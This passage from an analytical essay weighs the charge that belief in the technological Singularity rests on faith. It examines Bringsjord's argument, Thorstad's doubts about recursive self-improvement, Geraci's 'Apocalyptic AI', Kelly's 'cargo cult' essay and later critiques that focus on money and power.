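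Some researchers hold that the first premise has already come true. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes an argument based on judging machines as we judge people, by increasingly demanding tiers of evidence. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chalmers's definition of AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, is harder to apply when a machine far outdoes most people at some tasks and fails at others they find easy. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts this unevenness and argues against treating intelligence as a single linear quantity. On that view, neither odd failures nor brilliance at one kind of task can settle whether a machine has general intelligence. The first premise is surely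 now at least probable, though it may not be evident yet.

### What greater intelligence consists in

"Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic" (2012) gives two reasons for thinking that the premises are not even probable. One is that AI has taken too long. The paper dates AI's beginnings to Aristotle's logic, more than two thousand years ago, and complains that computers with hardware far faster than the brain still can't program as well as a mediocre novice. It concedes that this "isn't much of an argument". For most of that period there were no electronic computers, which had existed for less than a century by 2012. Repeated failure is some evidence that a task is very hard, but the later successes have to be counted as well.

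Their more principled reason concerned the word "intelligent". Anyone who thinks the premises are probable must hold that machines with a higher level of intelligence than humans (AI+) will probably arrive. They argued that anyone who knows this must know what the difference in intelligence consists of. They had "scoured" believers' writings for an account of this difference and found none, so they concluded that believers held their view without the usual grounds.

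There was such an account in 2012. Bringsjord (2025), in *Variegated Common Sense Versus the Science of Universal Intelligence*, himself cites a theory that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, as an example of work that defines and measures intelligence below, at and beyond the human level. Hutter is also one of the four commentators whom Chalmers counted as wholeheartedly in favour of the singularity. Roughly, the theory scores an agent by the reward it can expect in every computable environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

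Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the agent's expected reward there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K in every case. Bringsjord thinks poorly of the theory, but it does define "more intelligent".

People can often tell that one thing exceeds another without a theory of the difference. For example, they knew that some days were hotter than others long before they understood heat.

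Vinge offered a more practical standard: a machine that passes the Turing test and is then run much faster. He called this "weak superhumanity" because he expected real superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed. He thought this standard gave the discussion a goal as specific as Turing's. A mind a thousand times faster than a human one would get through a century of thought in about five weeks.

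The authors had already dismissed speed. They wrote that programmers have long known an algorithm for perfect chess, so aliens who could run it on faster hardware wouldn't impress them much. Nor would a future system that could drive every vehicle on the planet at once, since its core functions would be trivial. In the Mind Matters interview, Bringsjord added that nobody admires Aristotle for working quickly, and that Proust could take a long time over a sentence. He is right that speed alone doesn't make bad thinking good. But Vinge imagined speeding up a mind that already thinks as well as a person, and that mind would finish work that no person lives long enough to finish.

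The authors demand a difference in the *functions* that humans and AI+ can compute. No such difference is possible if both are ordinary computers, as the authors assume at this point for the sake of argument, because any two general-purpose computers can compute exactly the same functions given enough time and memory. Yet, as Chalmers observed, minds at the Turing level would then range from mice through apes and ordinary people to Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top. The authors' standard therefore doesn't measure intelligence, since it can't distinguish Einstein from a patient clerk with a pencil.

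Mathematical proof shows how odd the demand is. A computer could in principle find any formal proof, including every one that humans have found, by listing every possible string of symbols and checking each one, so finding a proof never takes a machine beyond the Turing level. A machine that solved famous open problems would therefore not meet the demand, taken literally, although it would give a believer something definite to point to when asked what greater intelligence looks like.

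Bringsjord and his co-authors also imagined a believer citing machines that solve more cases of the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes it true. They attributed this progress to speed as well. But a machine can also solve more cases by using a better method, and Bringsjord himself said in the interview that finding the right process is the hard part.

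### AI that improves AI

On the later premises, in which AI builds AI+ and AI+ builds AI++, the authors said very little, only that they had "no reason to think" AI could take the first of these steps. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, supplied the missing case. He granted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and attacked the assumption that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude beyond us. He gave five reasons for doubt:

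- **Burden of proof:** such growth would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- **Ideas:** good ones get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one.
- **Bottlenecks:** if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole is only ten times faster.
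- **Physical limits:** chips need energy and expensive factories, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across.
- **Weak returns:** exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in such tasks as chess, Go and weather prediction.

Chalmers had relied on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He added that Chalmers confused intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than Turing but unable to design a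 computer.

Thorstad's objections work best against a sudden explosion. In one model he criticises, from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. The 2012 paper attacks a belief that allows a century. If "vastly more intelligent" means a thousandfold increase, and if such a number makes sense at all, growth of about 7 per cent a year would be enough to get there in that time. Diminishing returns would have to be severe to prevent growth that slow.

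Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. This looks like one of Thorstad's bottlenecks, since faster coding helps little when the work then has to wait for a human. But this is only one laboratory's account of itself, and others may be progressing differently.

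The second premise still has more support than it did in 2012, since AI now writes most of a leading laboratory's production code, although people direct the work. Thorstad's doubts are strongest against the third premise, which requires the improvement to continue until machines are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Even a period of rapid progress could not establish this, because fast growth often levels off. Thorstad cites a 1960 model which projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if the growth of that time continued.

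### Bringsjord's later statements

Bringsjord does not seem to have softened his view. In an interview that Mind Matters published in December 2022, apparently recorded earlier, he went well beyond the 2012 paper and called the Singularity a mathematical impossibility. He described two tasks that he said no machine could do, though chatbots now do both easily. One was to turn a single given sentence into a coherent 500-word story. The other was to work out how many apples to add to three and five to reach the seventh prime number, and explain why. (The seventh prime is 17, so the answer is nine.)

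By 2024 Bringsjord accepted that AI was becoming more sophisticated but maintained that it lacked rigorous formal reasoning, according to Mind Matters' *Exploring the Capabilities and Limitations of AI with Dr. Selmer Bringsjord*. In his 2025 abstract, he imagined aliens offering to solve humanity's problems within the hour, and judged that today's kind of AI would give "well nigh useless" advice on whether to accept. On his home page in 2026, he still recommended his argument for hypercomputing minds as a warm-up for a forthcoming book on whether AI will match human intelligence.

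## Other comparisons of AI futurism with religion, and the answers to them

Writers have compared expectations about AI with religion since before 2012, but they have meant different things by it. Some mean that the story of the Singularity is structured like a religious story. Others mean that people believe it because they are afraid to die, that nobody has evidence for it, or that it brings money and followers to those who tell it. Each claim needs a different kind of proof, and only the claim about lack of evidence resembles the charge of fideism.

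### A story with a religious shape

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to a set of ideas that the roboticist Hans Moravec developed and Kurzweil made popular. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe it as a belief with four parts:

- The world divides into mind and body, and likewise into machine and biology, software and hardware.
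- People feel out of place in it, because biological minds learn slowly and then die.
- A glorious new world of computation will put this right, as artificial minds spread across the universe in what Moravec called a "Mind Fire".
- Human beings will live there too, having escaped death by uploading, which means copying their minds into machines.

Geraci argues that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed this structure from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. He draws on Revelation, Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, and 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, two Jewish works from the decades after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, among other sources. He sees the same influence in the order of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem replaces the old world. In Apocalyptic AI, technology makes a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological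 life.

AI futurism also closely resembles modern popular Christianity. Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), a best-selling guide to the end of the world, and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) both lay out the future in stages and place the great changes within a generation.

| | Lindsey | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign that it has begun** | The founding of Israel in 1948 | The quickening pace of technology |
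| **Cause** | God | Human technology, then superhuman intelligence |
| **Departure from this world** | Believers rise to meet Christ in the air | Advanced civilisations may create a new universe and leave this one |
| **Last stage** | Christ takes the atoms of the galaxy apart and makes a new heaven and earth | Intelligence saturates the universe and may spread to others |

Lindsey and Kurzweil describe similar stages, but the difference in what causes those stages matters more. Kurzweil's future depends on work that engineers must do first, and anyone can check whether they are doing it, whereas Lindsey's readers could only choose a side and wait.

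Much of the resemblance to religion also lies in ideas that the 2012 paper's Singularity doesn't include. Good's argument doesn't depend on uploading, immortality or a glorious new world. Someone could accept all of it while believing that uploading is nonsense and that intelligent machines will make everyone miserable.

In *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind*, a commentary on Chalmers's article, Steinhart (2012) lists several older forerunners: the Stoics, Hegel, the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the historian Henry Adams, who proposed a law of acceleration in 1904. Chalmers found the connections fascinating, but remarked that very few of the theological works involve an intelligence explosion. They describe minds greater than ours and history progressing towards a culmination, but seldom minds that design better minds, so Good is unlikely to have taken that idea from them.

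Steinhart himself gave a theological version. An old objection to the argument from design is that a divine designer would need a designer too, and so would that designer. Steinhart reversed this series, so that it starts with a barely divine god and each god designs a better one. He calls these gods "just big computers".

A likeness to the Bible doesn't prove that Moravec or Kurzweil borrowed from it, since people in any culture may dislike dying and hope for something better. Evidence of what they read and were taught would help a historian make that case, but even proof of borrowing would not show whether their ideas are right. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle distrusted the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. The likeness was real but had no bearing on whether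 Lemaître was right, which astronomers could judge much better after they reported faint microwave radiation in 1965.

Origins do matter when the popularity of a belief is itself offered as evidence. The fact that many engineers expect the Singularity supports it only if they would be less likely to expect it were it not coming. The relevant quantity is a ratio:

P(engineers expect it | it is coming) / P(engineers expect it | it is not coming)

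If a culture steeped in the Book of Revelation makes people in the field equally likely to expect the Singularity whether or not it is coming, their expectation is not evidence for it. If Geraci's history is correct, it is a reason to discount appeals to what these people believe. It does not affect their arguments, which anyone can examine without knowing where they came from.

Geraci and Robinson also hold that people who advocate a future of immortal uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work". Perhaps they have, but not all religious people ignore evidence. One example is the Panacea Society, a sect in the English town of Bedford, on whose lawns the 2018 conference that their essay introduces was held. The Society offered a cure for all ills, which was tap water infused with a square of linen that had received their prophet's breath. The cure didn't work, but the Society sent the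 linen free to thousands of people around the world and asked them only to report the results. A vast archive of their letters survives.

### The hope of not dying

Several believers in the Singularity hope for something very like resurrection. According to Steinhart, Moravec discussed it in 1988, the physicist Frank Tipler holds that computers of the far future will resurrect us all, and Kurzweil says he will use advanced technology to bring back his dead father. It is natural to suspect that the wish led to the forecast. Terror management theory, a school of psychology, could explain how, since it holds that people who know they will die cling to worldviews that promise some kind of survival.

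Sigmund Freud made a similar diagnosis of religion in *The Future of an Illusion*. He called a belief an illusion when a wish plays a large part in producing it, and added that an illusion need not be false. A poor girl may dream that a prince will marry her, and occasionally one does. So even a successful diagnosis would leave open whether the belief is true. It would bear on whether believers are relying on something other than evidence. To establish that, a psychologist would have to show that people's forecasts vary with their wishes, for instance that those who fear death more expect the Singularity sooner than others who have seen the same evidence.

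The idea that people hold these beliefs for comfort does not easily explain believers who expect AI to kill them. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction this decade above 10 per cent. Beth Singler, who spoke at the Bedford conference, argues that anxiety lies behind both the hopes and the fears. She may be right, but an explanation that fits both hope and fear is very hard to test, and people are sometimes anxious about real dangers.

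There is also a philosophical objection to the hope of surviving as a copy in a machine. Suppose a machine runs two copies of your mind, each with your memories and your sense of being you. They cannot both be you, because they are two people and you are one. Neither has a better claim than the other, so perhaps neither is you. If so, a single copy might also be only a duplicate, which would mean that you had died.

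One reply is that personal identity does not require an exact match. A man of fifty shares few beliefs and almost no atoms with the baby he once was, but he is the same person because he changed gradually, without a break. On this view, somebody might survive the slow replacement of his body by electronics, but a program that a machine builds decades after his death would have neither his body nor an unbroken connection with him. The reply therefore allows for a kind of technological immortality but not for the resurrection of the dead. The dispute has no bearing on whether machines will become vastly more intelligent than people.

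### Kelly's five assumptions

The charge most similar to the 2012 one came from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argued that the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover depends on five assumptions without any evidence, which makes it "more akin to a religious belief". The essay first appeared in Backchannel, according to Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult*, and a copy under *Wired*'s name is dated 25 April 2017. The Singularity in the 2012 paper requires less than the takeover does, as the last column shows.

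| Assumption | Kelly's objection | Does the 2012 paper's Singularity need it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter exponentially | Only the resources that go into it grow that way | No, since slower growth could be enough within a century |
| AI will be general-purpose, like us | Human minds are specialised too, and no design can be best at everything | Only in part, since several kinds of machine could share the work |
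| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | A mind's material affects how it thinks in real time | No, since the machines need not think like people |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No other physical quantity is infinite | No, since a distant limit would do |
| Superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Discoveries also need experiments, which take time | No |

Kelly's argument about limits is the least convincing. Intelligence could have a limit far above the human level, just as the speed of light is finite but about thirty million times as fast as a sprinter. He reasonably asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum, but he gives no evidence that they are.

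Kelly's objection to what he calls "thinkism", the idea that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back, is much better. He says that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and that thinking harder doesn't make cells grow faster. Inventing new kinds of minds, he argues, also takes data and trial and error. This is a good reason to doubt that machines would transform medicine in an afternoon, but a weaker reason to doubt what they could do over a century, or in subjects such as mathematics that don't need a laboratory.

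Kelly also asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that intelligence is a hierarchy of levels, and that each new level requires exponentially more computation and algorithmic complexity. Because those inputs were growing exponentially, AI would reach new levels at a steady pace. He thought few levels remained before that of the human neocortex, so he was comfortable with his date of 2029. Kelly was entitled to point out that steady progress is nearly the opposite of an explosion. But Kurzweil had answered the request for evidence with a model and a date, which a fideist would not have needed.

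The copy of Kelly's essay on his website, The Technium, ends with the cargo cults of the Pacific. During the Second World War, aircraft dropped food and goods on remote islands, and after the flights stopped, some islanders prayed for their return. Kelly imagines believers in superhuman AI waiting in the same way, decade after decade. The comparison is a little unfair to the islanders. They had seen the cargo arrive but misjudged what caused the deliveries, so they are poor examples of belief without evidence.

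Kelly's argument is more careful than his subtitle, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He calls superhuman AI a religious idea "at this moment" and admits that he could be wrong. He also puts the chance of some kind of singularity above zero and supports work on making AI friendly. His claim is therefore open to revision, and the evidence about what machines can do has changed greatly since 2017. His own view seems to have changed less. In September 2026 Gilman introduced him as someone who refuses to believe in either heaven or hell.

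*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, found Kelly's case unconvincing. The post considered it "almost certain" that machine intelligence would eventually surpass ours, quite possibly within our lifetimes, but did not consider the Singularity imminent. Critics who call belief in the Singularity a faith often treat whether superhuman machines will come and whether they will come soon as one question.

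### Money, power and sects

More recent critics have focused on who profits from the belief more than on the evidence for it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan called the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argued that executives make themselves look indispensable by warning that AI could destroy humanity, and that they justify enormous spending and discourage regulation by racing to build it first. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to the people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is directed by an algorithm.

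His main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that it was about profit and never about saving humanity. The board did lose to money and staff loyalty, but this doesn't show what the staff believed, since an employee who sincerely thought superintelligence was near might also have wanted Altman back.

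To prove that the belief serves power and has no other support, O'Sullivan would need to show that people adopt it when it benefits them and drop it when it harms their interests. His own account of the idea's history makes this difficult, because it traces the idea to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s and to an internet subculture that adopted it long before anyone could sell it. Some people have also made sacrifices for the belief. Gilman describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and declared that the industry was racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

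O'Sullivan acknowledges that abstract work on superintelligence clarified real questions about control and long-term risk, and he says his proposals for democratic control of AI do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. He does note that since the middle of the last century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. That record is a reason to distrust the forecasters' dates.

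Becker (2025), in *More Everything Forever*, attacks a wider set of hopes, including the hope that trillions of people will live in space, served by superintelligent machines. He calls the outlook an "ideology of technological salvation", in which technology will take care of the rest once people align AI and avert the apocalypse. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reviewed the book and compared its subjects with the alchemists at the court of Rudolf II in Prague, who also sought endless wealth and life and had influence with a ruler. He says the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China mainly because it expected self-improving AI soon.

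Farrell, a political scientist, is fairer to the believers than the comparison with alchemy suggests. He agrees with Becker that their visions are "not inherently stupid", and he thinks most believers are sincere. He suggests that the visions may have helped to produce the technology, much as Max Weber thought that Calvinists' fear of damnation helped to produce modern capitalism. If so, the belief is unusual among prophecies, because people who hold it can help to make it true. That would not justify the first believers, who had only hope to go on, but later believers can cite the technology as evidence.

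Alchemy is also a poor example for dismissing a goal as an old dream, because physicists have turned other metals into gold, though in minute quantities and at great expense. The alchemists were wrong about their methods, and it took chemistry and physics to show that. Similarly, the fact that AI debates began in science fiction does not settle them. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* quotes a paper in which Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace these debates to the fiction of the 1990s, especially Vinge's. Good had described the intelligence explosion three decades earlier, although Geraci and Robinson note that he too advised readers to take science fiction seriously.

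In *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, an opinion piece for the *Washington Post*, Shullenberger (2026) argues that the technology industry used to concern itself with means, but turned to ultimate ends with AI. He compares Silicon Valley to the "burned-over district", the part of New York State that religious revivals swept in the early nineteenth century, and the AI companies to feuding sects. His best evidence is a text that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading voice on the dangers of AI, wrote as a teenager, calling the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life".

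That does sound like religion, but it concerns what is worth pursuing, and people can worship or dread a thing whether or not it will ever arrive. Yudkowsky has since turned radically against AI, so thinking about it ended at least his devotion to building it. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, compares Elon Musk's remark that money won't matter in 2036 to a preacher's vision. Perhaps it is one, but it has a date, so people can check in 2036 whether it came true.

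### Answers from the accused

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI will cure most cancers and double the human lifespan. Farrell likens these predictions to the promises of the Philosopher's Stone. Amodei has himself objected to religious thinking about AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he complained of people who talk like prophets leading others to salvation, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he warned against treating the risks of AI in a quasi-religious way. He therefore accepts the standard his critics apply, and whether his forecasts meet it depends on the reasons he gives for them.

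Other writers welcome the comparison. Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, considers the idea of the Singularity compatible with religion. Christian thinkers have also borrowed from futurism. Steinhart cites several, including the physicist and priest John Polkinghorne, who used something like uploading to explain how God might raise the dead. The resemblance does not show that either religious or futurist belief lacks support.

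Kurzweil answered the charge in *The Singularity Is Near*, writing that being a "Singularitarian" is a matter of understanding, not faith. This claim proves little, since most people think they understand the world. But Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he inferred from past trends. Steinhart compares this to Halley's use of Newton's laws to predict the return of his comet. Steinhart also says sceptics may reject Kurzweil's law as pseudo-science if the Singularity does not come as predicted.

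Steinhart then suggests that believers could keep their belief by saying that the law holds across a series of universes, each better than the last. Ours was too primitive, but the Singularity would happen in one of its descendants. He admits that this is extremely speculative, and he is exploring an idea, not reporting what Kurzweil thinks. No observation in this universe could count against such a belief, and a disappointed forecaster who adopted it would have given up the claim to understanding that Kurzweil made.
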